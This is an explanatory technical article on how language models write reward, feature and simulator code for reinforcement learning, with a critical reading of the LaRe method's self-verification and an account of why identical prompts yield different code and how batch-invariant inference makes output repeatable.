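# Randomness and hallucination in code that language models write for learning systems, and what self-verification can fix

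## How code written by a language model becomes part of a learning system

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score, and shifts towards actions that scored well. Engineers have traditionally written all the surrounding code by hand, including the code that calculates the score. In recent years researchers have begun asking language models to write parts of this code. A generated component is code that a language model writes and a learning system then runs many times. A language model can return different code each time it receives the same request, and the code can rely on things that do not exist or use existing things as if they meant something else.

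### The learning system

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview, describes the set-up as a loop between an agent and an environment. At each step the agent receives the current state (the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, say, or the layout of a maze), and a rule called the policy picks an action. The environment moves to a new state, and a reward function turns what just happened into a number. An episode is one pass through this loop from a start to an end: the robot falls over, the agent reaches the exit, or time runs out. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

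$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the policy, often a neural network, to increase the expected return.

The network's starting weights, the agent's exploratory moves and the layout of each new maze are all random. The training seed is the number that initializes the random-number generator, so it determines these choices. Two runs of the same code with different seeds can produce policies of quite different quality, so researchers repeat an experiment over several seeds.

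The difficulty is often that rewards are rare. In DoorKey, a small maze task from the MiniGrid collection, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal, and it is rewarded only for reaching the goal. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, trained agents on an eight-by-eight version with that reward alone and got a success rate of 2.3%. A reward function with hand-tuned bonuses for the intermediate steps raised it to 100%.

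In the extreme case, a task gives a reward only once, at the end of the episode. Qu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Latent Reward*, using simulated robots whose episodes last up to 1,000 steps. After each episode, the training program has to work out which of up to 1,000 actions led to the reward, which is known as the credit assignment problem. A common assumption is that the final reward is the sum of unseen rewards for each step, so every episode gives one equation with up to 1,000 unknowns. Knowing in advance which parts of the state matter for the task would greatly narrow the possible solutions. Their method, LaRe, gets that knowledge from a language model in the form of code.

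### Three kinds of generated component

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the text is complete. Python code is also text, so a prompt that describes the task, the contents of the state, and the required form of the function will usually produce a function of that form. This process does not run the function or interact with the environment, so either one requires a separate step.

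The most direct thing to ask for is a reward function. In the interface that Wang and colleagues use, the function receives everything known about the step that has just finished, and returns a reward. A toy version for DoorKey fits in five lines:

```python
def reward_fn(obs, action, reward, terminated, truncated, info, state):
    if info["carrying"] == "key" and not state.get("had_key"):
        state["had_key"] = True
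        reward = reward + 0.2
    return reward, state
```

The `info` dictionary holds facts about the current step, such as the object in the agent's hands. The variable `state` is a scratchpad that lasts for one episode and, despite its name, is unrelated to the state of the environment. The function adds 0.2 to the environment's reward the first time the agent holds the key and otherwise returns that reward unchanged. The training program calls the function after every action, so a run of one million steps, the length that Liu, Liang and colleagues chose in *ProDVI* (2026) for a set of simulated-robot tasks, would make a million calls. Repeating the run over ten seeds would make ten million.

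A feature function sits one stage earlier. It turns a raw state into a few task-relevant numbers, from which the reward is then worked out. In HumanoidStandup, one of the tasks in the LaRe experiments, a simulated human body has to get up off the floor and stay up, and 376 numbers describe the body. Qu and colleagues print a generated function that reduces these, together with the 17 motor torques of the action, to six factors: the height of the torso, its orientation, how fast it is moving, the angles of the joints, their speeds, and the effort in the motors. The last factor is 1/(1 + ‖a‖), where ‖a‖ is the overall size of the torques, so it equals 1 when the motors are idle and falls towards 0 as the torques grow. A neural network then learns how to convert the six factors into a reward for each step. *LLM-Empowered State Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a similar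 method, but it keeps the raw state, adds the generated numbers to it, and has the language model write a reward function that uses those numbers.

The third kind is a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to get one from a language model. The model can act as the simulator by predicting each next state itself, or it can write a program that does so. For DoorKey, such a program would contain rules like "moving forward into a locked door leaves the agent where it is".

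The program's purpose is to let a planner simulate sequences of actions and pick the one that ends best. MiniGrid has seven actions, so looking five moves ahead by brute force takes 7 + 49 + 343 + 2,401 + 16,807 = 19,607 calls to the program for a single decision. A short Python function can easily handle that many calls, but making them to a large language model would be impractical. In *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, Dainese, Merler and colleagues (2024) give efficiency as one reason for planning with such programs, which they call code world models.

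### Why errors here are unlike errors in a chat answer

Someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may spot the mistake and ask again, but nobody reads the million outputs of a reward function. The language model writes the code once, and any error in it recurs on every call that reaches the faulty line. Such errors do not average out over a long run, as random noise might.

Worse, the learner optimises against the code. A small error in a reward function, even in a part of the task nobody cares about, becomes a serious problem if it yields a high reward, because training pushes the agent towards it. In one DoorKey run by Wang and colleagues, the generated function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. A programmer skimming the line might well approve it, since moving forward sounds like progress. But with their discount factor of 0.99, an agent that moved forward at every step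 of a very long episode would collect a discounted return close to 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2. If a quarter of the steps were turns, the return would still be about 1.5. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. It also ends the episode, so as long as plenty of time remains, the agent gives up about 1.5 in future rewards to receive 1. The trained agent walked in circles, accumulating a high reward with a success rate of about 5%.

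That code never crashed. The only symptom was a poor result, which has many possible causes, such as an unlucky training seed, a task that is too hard, or a bonus too small to guide learning. The same paper reports that a bonus that small is hard to tell apart from a failure of the training algorithm. On BlockedUnlockPickup, another MiniGrid task, success stayed below 1% under every method tested, including hand-written rewards, so a low score there is no evidence against the generated code.

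Some faults, such as one in the HumanoidStandup function, may not show up in the results at all. The function's second factor should favour an upright torso. The torso's orientation is given as four numbers, and a comment in the code lists 0, 0, 0, 1 as the ideal. The factor is one minus the sum of the numbers' absolute values, so the ideal scores 0, the highest score available. But 1, 0, 0, 0 also scores 0, and it represents the same torso turned upside down. This is a semantic error, meaning that the code runs but computes the wrong thing. The error could be harmless in practice, because the network that weighs the six factors can learn to rely on the other five, or it could reduce performance without anyone noticing.

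How much an error matters depends on where the learning system uses the code. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write rough next-state functions for simulated robots, and used them only to pretrain part of the agent's network. The agent then learns from real transitions and rewards, which can correct what the pretraining got wrong, so the method can tolerate inaccurate programs. Errors in a reward function aren't corrected this way, because the function's output defines success for the learner.

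### Variation and hallucination

Qu and colleagues group "inherent randomness and hallucinations" in the model's inference together, but these are different problems, and a remedy for one does not necessarily affect the other.

Inference randomness is variation in the output when the prompt stays the same. Suppose someone asks twice for a DoorKey reward function. The first answer is the five-line function above. The second gives the agent 0.01 the first time it enters each square, to encourage exploration. An eight-by-eight grid has 64 squares, so this bonus adds up to at most 0.64 per episode, which is less than the reward of 1 for reaching the goal. One of these functions may train a much better agent than the other, even though neither contains anything false.

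A hallucination is content that the model presents as real or correct although it is neither in the prompt nor true. Suppose that a third answer uses `info["has_key"]`, a field that the environment does not supply. Python stops with an error when it reaches that line. If the answer uses `info.get("has_key")` instead, which is equally ordinary Python, the call returns `None`, the agent never receives the bonus, and training continues without an error.

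Code can also misread something that does exist without raising an error. In MiniGrid, action 2 is moving forward and action 3 is picking up. A function that attaches its pick-up bonus to action 2 rewards every step forward, which encourages the same circling as before. An observer who saw only the two agents could not tell that one agent's behavior came from a badly judged bonus and the other's from a factual error. Wang and colleagues found both undocumented fields and wrong action numbers in functions that a language model wrote from a basic prompt.

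Their later experiments come close to separating variation from hallucination. When the prompt spelled out every action and every field, automated checks found no undocumented fields and no invalid action numbers in any function that the team evaluated. Results still varied widely. With Claude Haiku 4.5 writing one function per run, ten runs on a task called KeyCorridor averaged 52.1% success, with a standard deviation of 44.3 percentage points. Each run had its own training seed as well as its own function, so the spread cannot all be attributed to the code. The checks also covered only names and numbers, so a function could still have used a valid field or action with the wrong meaning.

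Samples can also agree and all be wrong. If a model's training text is full of similar mazes in which `has_key` is a real field, then `has_key` may be by far the most probable continuation, and all ten samples will contain it. Always taking the most probable token would remove nearly all the variation but keep the mistake. Agreement among samples is therefore weak evidence that they are right, since they may share a source of error, and samples can differ without any of them being wrong.

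### The order of the work

Putting a generated component into service takes roughly six steps, though few projects do them all with equal care. Developers first describe the task, list the fields the code may use and fix the form of the function. The language model then writes one or more candidates. If there are several, the developers choose one or have the model merge them. They run the result on sample inputs to see whether it works at all, and feed any error message back to the model. Next they train an agent on it, sometimes in a short trial before the full run. They should keep checking the code once it is in use, because an agent that improves will reach states that none of the sample inputs contained. For example, a function tested only on a humanoid lying on the floor has not been tested on one that is standing up.

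## The LaRe procedure for generating and checking reward code

LaRe carries out the first four of these steps and then goes straight to full training. The language model writes a feature function before the agent takes its first action and is not used again. Qu and colleagues published the method in the AAAI conference proceedings in April 2025. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, so the error rates below are for a model now more than two years old.

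### The prompt

The prompt has two parts. One is a role instruction, which is the same for every task. It tells the model to work out what the task demands, consider which good and bad behaviours would show up in the observation (the numbers that describe the state) or in the action, and then write a Python function that returns a list of "evaluation factors". A few notes follow, including instructions to avoid dividing by zero, to focus on the most relevant factors and to use as little of the observation as possible. Another note, "Do not use information you are not given!", is the prompt's only direct defence against hallucination.

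The task part describes the goal and explains what the numbers in the observation mean. Qu and colleagues took this material from the benchmarks' public documentation, so a new task needs little writing by hand. The model must reply in a fixed format with three fields (its understanding of the task, its analysis and its code) so that a script can extract the function.

The task description for HumanoidStandup asks the robot to stand up and asks for safe control without excessive torque. The generated function includes a factor for torque, and it agrees with the benchmark's true reward on height and safe control. Qu and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that the model understood the task, but the prompt had already stated both goals. The factors for joint angles and steady movement come more from the model's own knowledge.

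### From five candidates to one function that runs

The program sends the same prompt several times:

$$\xi_1, \xi_2, \dots, \xi_n \leftarrow \mathcal{M}(task, role) \qquad (3)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the language model, *task* and *role* are the two parts of the prompt, and each $\xi_i$ is one complete reply, including the reasoning and the code. The arrow means the reply is a random sample. Qu and colleagues set n to 5 for all tasks.

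Next comes self-prompting. The model receives its own five replies and writes a sixth:

$$\xi \leftarrow \mathcal{M}(task, role, \xi_{1 \dots n}) \qquad (4)$$

The added instruction asks for a new function that includes all the factors from the earlier ones, plus any important factors they missed. No step scores or discards candidates, and the instruction requires the model to keep even a badly conceived factor. The instruction also conflicts with the earlier note about using as little of the observation as possible, and GPT-4o had to resolve that conflict itself. The merged function is new code, so it can contain bugs that none of the five candidates had.

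Pre-verification then tests the merged function by running it:

$$err \leftarrow verify(\phi, \bar{s}); \qquad \xi \leftarrow \mathcal{M}(task, role, \xi_{1 \dots n}, err) \qquad (5)$$

LaRe runs the feature function $\phi$, extracted from the model's reply, on $\bar{s}$, a set of random state-action pairs that the researchers collected beforehand. If Python stops with an error, LaRe sends the error message *err* back to the model, which writes another function. The loop repeats until a function runs without an error.

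Suppose the function for HumanoidStandup reads `observation[:, 400]`. The observation has only 376 numbers, so Python raises an index error, which is passed back to the model. If the function reads column 40 instead of column 4, no error occurs because column 40 exists, so the loop ends and the agent trains on the wrong number.

As equation 5 is written, the model receives the five original candidates and the error message, but not the merged function that failed. It therefore merges the candidates again instead of repairing the faulty line, as a programmer probably would. The actual program may differ from the equation, and Python error messages often quote the faulty line anyway. The published algorithm sets no limit on the number of rounds.

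Self-verification in LaRe only checks whether the code runs in the Python interpreter. The name can mislead, since the model never assesses whether its function is right.

### Fitting a reward to the factors

Qu and colleagues call the list of factors for each step the latent reward, and the neural network that converts it into a single reward is the decoder. Training adjusts the decoder so that its rewards add up to the reward that the environment gave for the whole episode:

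$$\hat{R}(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_\psi\big(\phi(s_t, a_t)\big), \qquad \min_{\psi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim D} \Big[ \big( R(\tau) - \hat{R}(\tau) \big)^2 \Big] \qquad (6)$$

In this formula, $\tau$ is an episode, $D$ is the store of episodes the agent has collected so far, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them. $R(\tau)$ is the single reward at the end of the episode, $T$ is the number of steps, and $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. The decoder $f_\psi$ has adjustable weights $\psi$, and $\hat{R}(\tau)$ is the total it predicts for the episode. The formula squares the difference between the true and predicted totals, so large differences count for much more than small ones.

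In each training cycle, the agent plays an episode and adds it to the store, the program adjusts the decoder on a batch of stored episodes, and the policy trains on the decoder's latest rewards. The program keeps improving the decoder throughout but doesn't change the feature function that the language model wrote.

This arrangement gives LaRe some protection against poor factors. Take a function with two factors, one for height and one that is simply wrong, and suppose that the agent has played three episodes:

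| Episode | Height factor, summed | Faulty factor, summed | True reward for the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| C | 20 | 4 | 20 |

In this simplified example, the decoder multiplies each factor by a weight and adds the results. Episodes A and B differ only in the faulty factor and earned the same reward, so the best weight for that factor is 0. The weight for height is then 1, and the decoder predicts all three totals exactly. If the language model had instead written a reward function that adds the two factors, the episodes would score 14, 18 and 24. Episode B would score higher than episode A, and training would push the agent to increase the faulty factor.

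The protection depends on the data. If the two factors had risen and fallen together in every episode, a weight of 0.5 on each would fit as well as 1 and 0, so fitting the decoder would not necessarily remove the faulty one. Later episodes may distinguish the two factors, since the fitting continues as the agent reaches new states. The decoder also can't restore anything that the feature function left out, so two steps with identical factors always get identical rewards, however different the steps were.

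Qu and colleagues found that LaRe consistently outperformed a reward function that the language model wrote directly, an approach modelled on Eureka, an earlier method for generating reward code. They suggest that the model may relate the factors to the reward incorrectly when it has to do so unaided, which is the problem in the toy example. But the comparison favours LaRe, because its decoder learns from the true reward of every episode and a directly written function doesn't use that information. The result therefore supports fitting to data, but it isn't evidence that a language model writes better feature functions than reward functions.

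An intermediate version of LaRe has no decoder. It gives each factor only a plus or minus sign and adds up the signed factors to get the reward. The signs come from the same kind of fit to episode totals. Even this crude version beat an agent that had only the reward at the end of the episode, so knowing which direction is good for each factor evidently helped a lot.

Newer language models still have difficulty writing rewards directly. *medR* (2026) tested several models, including GPT-5, on writing reward code for medical treatment policies, and the results were consistently worse than those of a more structured method. In the sepsis task, the policy trained on GPT-5's code scored 0.73 on the survival measure but 0.50 on a measure of competence, apparently because it treated patients inefficiently or unsafely. This unevenness between criteria differs from variation between repeated samples,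 but it is to be expected when the model has to balance the factors by itself.

### The experiments

The main tests used four tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and six from the Multi-Agent Particle Environment. The MuJoCo tasks involve an arm reaching for a target (Reacher), a two-legged walker (Walker2d), a running robot (HalfCheetah) and a humanoid standing up (HumanoidStandup). Their observations range from 11 to 376 numbers. In the multi-agent tasks, 6, 15 or 30 agents either spread out to cover a set of landmarks (Cooperative Navigation) or chase faster prey around obstacles (Predator-Prey).

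All ten tasks normally give a reward at every step. Qu and colleagues instead gave the agent only the sum of these rewards at the end of each episode. They still had the true step rewards, so they could compare the decoder's rewards with them. They ran each algorithm with five seeds.

LaRe outperformed the other methods for dividing up a final reward on both sets of tasks. It also came close to agents that received the true reward at every step, and on some tasks it beat them. Qu and colleagues credit factors such as stability, which the true reward leaves out. This explanation is hard to reconcile with equation 6, because training fits the decoder to the true total, so a factor that doesn't affect that total should get little weight. Perhaps the decoder's rewards are easier to learn from instead. The experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

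The MuJoCo tasks are old and well documented, so GPT-4o's training text may well have included descriptions of their rewards. To rule this out as the reason for LaRe's success, the researchers invented a task called Triangle Area, in which three agents try to form as large a triangle as possible without hitting obstacles. LaRe again beat the alternatives and roughly matched an agent trained on the true step rewards. Evidently, LaRe can work on tasks that were not in the language model's training text. Still, the factors that matter in Triangle Area (the triangle's area and the distance to an obstacle) are easy to guess from the task description.

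On three StarCraft battle scenarios, LaRe again did better than the other methods, though in one of them all the methods did worse than an agent with the true step rewards. Qu and colleagues also tried a version of HalfCheetah that gives a reward only if the robot ends up more than 500 units away. This reward is not a sum of step rewards, so it breaks the assumption behind equation 6, but LaRe still outperformed the other methods.

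The errors in the predicted step rewards are more direct evidence, because they do not depend on how well the policy trained. On HalfCheetah, LaRe's predictions were off by 0.7 on average. Ordinary return decomposition, which fits a network to the raw state in much the same way, was off by 9.6, and a randomized variant by 10.7. On Reacher the errors were 0.0002, 0.004 and 0.011, in the same order. These differences are large, but Qu and colleagues report them for only two of the ten tasks, and HumanoidStandup, with its faulty orientation factor, is not one of them.

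For four tasks they also report how closely the raw state and the generated factors track the true reward, and how often the generated code ran at the first attempt:

| Task | Numbers in raw state | Average correlation with true reward | Factors per function | Average correlation with true reward | Ran without pre-verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Navigation, 6 agents | 26 | 0.02 | 5.6 | 0.50 | 0% |
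| Predator-Prey, 6 agents | 28 | 0.01 | 5.4 | 0.12 | 20% |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.22 | 4.8 | 0.53 | 40% |
| HumanoidStandup | 376 | 0.20 | 5.6 | 0.49 | 40% |

Averaging the correlations puts the raw state at a disadvantage, because one of the humanoid's 376 numbers could correlate perfectly with the reward and barely change the average. The coefficient also measures only linear relationships. An agent one metre to the left of its landmark is as well placed as an agent one metre to the right, so its horizontal offset can have zero correlation with the reward even though the reward depends on it. The feature function calculates its factors from the state and action, so they give the decoder the same information, or less, in a more convenient form.

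A convenient representation of the state matters a good deal when there is only one reward per episode to learn from, but compressing the state is not enough by itself. Qu and colleagues replaced the generated function with a neural network trained to compress the state into a few numbers (a variational information bottleneck), and it did much worse than LaRe. LaRe's performance seems to depend mostly on the language model's knowledge of which quantities matter.

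### How much the executable rates show

With pre-verification, the executable rate was 100% on all four tasks. The procedure guarantees this, because the loop in equation 5 ends only when the function runs. A language model that needed fifty attempts would get the same score as one that needed two, so the number of rounds would be more useful. If 40% of attempts succeeded, independently of one another, the loop would need 2.5 attempts on average, and at 20% it would need five. Qu and colleagues do not report the number of rounds, or whether giving the model the error message worked better than asking again without it.

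The rates without pre-verification are more informative, though they seem to rest on very few functions. The paper doesn't give the number, but five functions per task would explain why all four rates are multiples of 20% and the average numbers of factors (5.6, 5.4, 4.8 and 5.6) are all multiples of 0.2. With ten functions, a rate of 30% or an average of 5.5 would also be possible, and the chance that none of the eight figures would take such a value is roughly 1 in 256.

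If there were five functions per task, none of the five ran on Cooperative Navigation, but GPT-4o may still be able to write working code for that task. If 45% of all the functions it might write would run, the chance of five failures in a row would be 0.55⁵, or about 5%. The result is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For two out of five, the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 85%.

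The differences between tasks therefore mean very little. Cooperative Navigation and HalfCheetah had two working functions out of ten between them. If those two had been distributed at random among the ten, both would have been in the same task 44% of the time. The combined result for all four tasks is more informative: five of the twenty functions ran (25%, with an interval from about 9% to 49%). It seems safe to conclude that most of GPT-4o's functions failed at the first attempt under this prompt, and that some kind of check was necessary.

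The loop eventually produced code that ran for Cooperative Navigation, where none had run at first. Pre-verification therefore works for errors that stop the program, but the executable rate doesn't measure whether the resulting code computes the right thing.

### Self-prompting and randomness

To test the merging step, Qu and colleagues trained agents with and without self-prompting. Agents did better with it, and the researchers conclude that self-prompting "effectively reduces randomness in LLM inference". But average results can improve without any reduction in randomness. If functions without merging led to scores of 40, 60 and 80, and functions with merging led to 50, 70 and 90, the average would rise by 10 and the spread would stay the same. To show that merging reduces randomness, the researchers would need to generate many functions each way and compare how much the results vary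 from one function to the next.

They also varied the number of candidates, n, on Walker2d and HumanoidStandup. The results were not sensitive to n as long as there were enough candidates, which the researchers take as further support for their claim. They may be right, since extra candidates should eventually stop helping if merging evens out the differences between samples. But the results would be just as flat if GPT-4o kept producing the same few factors. Both tests appear only as learning curves, with no separate figure for the variation between functions.

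The merging prompt also encourages the model to add factors that none of the candidates had. An improvement could come from these additions, or from the extra chance to reason about the task, rather than from merging itself. The ablation removes all three together, so it can't separate their effects.

### The assumption behind the theory

Qu and colleagues prove two results in LaRe's favour. One puts an upper limit on the error in the estimated rewards. The other puts an upper limit on the regret, meaning the total reward that the agent loses over K episodes because it does not yet follow the best policy. With probability greater than 1 − δ, the regret is at most

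$$\mathcal{O}\left( T \, \|\mathcal{D}\| \, \sqrt{K} \, \log \frac{KT}{\delta} \right)$$

where T is the length of an episode and $\|\mathcal{D}\|$ is the number of different combinations of factors that can occur. Without the feature function, $\|\mathcal{D}\|$ gives way to the number of possible state-action pairs, which is larger. A maze with 1,000 states and 7 actions has 7,000 pairs. If the feature function reduces these to 70 combinations, the limit becomes 100 times smaller. The limit on the error in the rewards also shrinks with $\|\mathcal{D}\|$, though more slowly.

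Both results assume that the true reward is a function of the generated factors. In symbols, there must be some function $f^*$ such that

$$r(s, a) = f^*\big(\phi(s, a)\big)$$

for every state and action. The torque factor in the HumanoidStandup function, 1/(1 + ‖a‖), is harmless in this respect, because a decoder can work backwards from it to ‖a‖. A function that left out torque altogether would violate the assumption, since the true reward includes a charge for effort. Two steps at the same height but with different torques would then look identical to the decoder, and no amount of further training could tell them apart.

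A feature function that ignores its input and always returns 1 allows only one combination of factors, so $\|\mathcal{D}\|$ is 1 and the formula gives its smallest possible limit. The function also passes pre-verification at once, because it runs without error on every input. But it is useless, since the decoder has to give every step the same reward. Only the assumption excludes this function, and pre-verification does not test that assumption.

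One can test the assumption at least roughly on the benchmarks, because the true step rewards are available. The tiny errors on Reacher suggest that it very nearly held there. In a real task with only a final reward, the remaining error in equation 6 gives a partial warning. If the decoder still predicts episode totals badly after long training, the factors may be missing something important, although a poorly trained decoder or a noisy reward would produce similar errors.

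The theory also does not closely match the experiments. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions, and an algorithm that deliberately explores wherever its reward estimates are uncertain. The simulated robots have continuous states, and the agents that controlled them learned by other algorithms. The bounds give reasonable support for using fewer, well-chosen features, but they cannot be used to check whether the features in a particular generated function are well chosen.

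### Later tests and variants

The closest thing to an outside test of LaRe is in *Skill-Latent Rewards* (Shoaeinaeini and Harrison, 2026), which uses LaRe as one of its baselines. The paper's own method, SKILL-LR, divides a task into subgoals, such as picking up the key and opening the door, and generates a reward that depends on the current subgoal. On the eight-by-eight DoorKey maze, with four seeds, LaRe learned steadily, but more slowly and less reliably than SKILL-LR.

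On a harder maze with two locked doors, LaRe completed training under only one of three seeds. In the other two runs, the network that predicts the return produced invalid numbers and training collapsed. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison attribute this to a reward that ignores the current subgoal. But RUDDER, an older method that uses no language model, failed in a similar way under all three seeds, so the network may have caused the failures. That network was an LSTM, which reads an episode in order and carries a memory from step to step, whereas the original LaRe decoder scores each step separately. The failures are therefore weak evidence about the method that Qu and colleagues published, and the DoorKey result is not a strict replication either.

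SKILL-LR also changes the order. It runs the candidates in the environment first, then asks the language model to select one that passed. LaRe merges the candidates first, which creates new code that has to be checked afterwards. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison did not test the effect of the change in order separately.

*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback via Large Language Model Multimodal Reward* (2025) uses a language model to divide the reward for a whole conversation among its turns, without the feature function. This avoids code that could crash, but the model must judge each conversation anew, so inference randomness can affect every reward separately.

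All the LaRe results are harder to interpret because Qu and colleagues report averages and standard deviations over five seeds without stating whether the five runs on a task used the same feature function. If they did, the standard deviations reflect only variation in training, and a new request to GPT-4o might produce a function that does much better or much worse. If each run had its own function, they combine variation in the code with variation in training, as in the KeyCorridor runs. The factor counts suggest that there were five functions per task, which is equally consistent with one function per run and with five candidates from a single run.

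*MLREF* (2026), a later method for generating reward functions for simulated robots, is clearer on this point. It ran the complete procedure three times for each task to offset the randomness of the language model, kept the best reward function, and then trained five policies on it with different seeds. Those five policies share one reward function, so the spread between them can only come from training. But reporting only the best of three hides the variation in the code. If the three functions led to scores of 40, 60 and 90, the published figure would be about 90, while a single run of the procedure would average about 63.

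## Why the same prompt gives different code, and how to measure it

Two replies to the same prompt differ mainly because a sampling program draws each token at random. Developers can reduce this randomness and, with some models, switch it off, but replies can still differ because of how the server does arithmetic. Measuring the variation is a separate problem, since agents trained with two functions that look different may perform equally well.

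### From scores to tokens

Strictly speaking, the neural network gives each token a score, and a formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token i, the sum runs over all the tokens in the model's vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 0.5, dividing by T doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0, and the probabilities become about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the highest-scoring token more likely.

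The formula does not work at T = 0 because it would divide by zero. At that setting, software instead always picks the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

Another common setting, top_p, controls nucleus sampling, which *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) credits to a 2020 paper by Holtzman and colleagues. The sampling program ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p, and draws only from that group. With p = 0.9 and T = 1, the probabilities of the first two tokens in the example add up to 0.91, so the program drops the third token and rescales the other two to 0.73 and 0.27. A real vocabulary contains many thousands of very unlikely tokens, and top_p stops the program from occasionally picking one.

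The network calculates the scores for each new token from everything written so far. If a DoorKey function begins with `if info["carrying"]`, the rest will probably be about picking up the key, while one that begins with `if info["agent_pos"]` will probably be about where the agent is standing. The program doesn't go back to change a token, so an early draw affects everything after it.

Small chances of departing from the usual choice add up over a whole function. Suppose that writing a function involves twenty choices, such as which event earns a bonus and how large the bonus is, and that at temperature T = 1 the model takes the usual option 95% of the time at each. If the choices are independent, the model takes the usual option at all twenty only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If each choice has two options, halving the temperature squares the odds of the usual one, from 19:1 to 361:1,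 which raises that 36% to about 95%.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical code

ChatGPT can give different code for the same prompt even with greedy decoding, which involves no random draws. In *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) sent each of 829 programming problems to ChatGPT five times and ran the five programs on the same tests. At a temperature of zero, 43.6% of the problems from the CodeContests collection had no test on which all five programs gave the same output. At the default temperature of 1, the figure was 75.8%. The cause was still in dispute at the time, with suggestions including rounding errors and unreliable calculations on graphics processors.

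Rounding is one reason the same prompt can give different code. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long addition can depend on the order of the numbers. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds 4 and 4 first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A model does a very large number of such additions to calculate a token's score.

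But rounding alone can't explain why the order would change from one request to the next. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, attributes the variation to other people using the server. It disputes a popular theory that the order depends on which of a graphics processor's many parallel cores finishes first. Multiplying the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on such a processor gives exactly the same result each time, and according to the post, a language model's calculations are normally just as repeatable.

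A server processes many requests together in a batch. When the batch is large, each core can add up a whole row of numbers by itself. When the batch is small, some cores would have nothing to do, so the software splits each sum between several cores and then adds the partial results. This changes the order of addition, which changes the rounding. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the user cannot see or control.

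A tiny change in the scores can change which token the model picks if two tokens are almost tied. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, traced one case in which a score went from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th step. This reversed the order of the top two tokens, and the rest of the text changed.

To see how often this happens, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The 992 then split further at later points where the top candidate tokens were nearly tied.

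Two runs of the same prompt have fewer chances to diverge when the output is short. Qi and colleagues had a model write function calls for 188 tasks and varied only the other requests in the batch. Two of the calls changed. A reward function is usually much longer than a function call, and a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before the code. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences in the early tokens of such models can lead to different chains of reasoning and affect accuracy.

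One result in the ChatGPT study fits the batch explanation well. When Ouyang and colleagues asked for five programs in a single request at a temperature of zero, the texts were identical, but when they made five separate requests, the texts differed substantially. The server may have processed the five answers to the single request together, with the same rounding. A developer who asks for five candidates this way could get the same program five times.

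The same prompt can also produce different texts when it is the only request in the batch. Qi and colleagues found this on an NVIDIA H100 processor using its default software for one part of the calculation. When they switched that software off, every repetition was identical. So the claim that the calculations themselves are repeatable holds for many set-ups but not all, and developers who need repeatability should test their own.

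### Repeatable output and its cost

Thinking Machines Lab's solution is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. Three of the model's operations involve long sums and needed new code. In attention, for example, which combines information from all the earlier tokens, the new code sets how many terms go into each partial sum instead of how many partial sums there are. It always divides 1,000 terms into three blocks of 256 and one of 232. With the new code for all three operations, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

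The fix made the server slower. Generating 1,000 short texts with a smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that the fix also slows requests that don't need it. In a test with 11 simultaneous requests, only one needed repeatable output, but the slower code had to process the whole batch, and the server's total output fell by 56%.

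SGLang and vLLM, two widely used open-source programs for running language models, now offer batch invariance. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's version, which builds on the Thinking Machines work. In vLLM, users turn on batch invariance with a single setting. vLLM's documentation page, *Batch Invariance*, still describes the feature as beta and says it may reduce speed, but the list of tested models includes large ones such as DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b.

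BlockLock keeps the ordinary code and fixes the layout of the batch, so that other requests no longer affect the order in which numbers are added. Qi and colleagues measured it at more than twice the speed of vLLM's batch-invariant mode. However, its guarantee holds only while the batch size stays the same, whereas vLLM's mode allows the size to vary.

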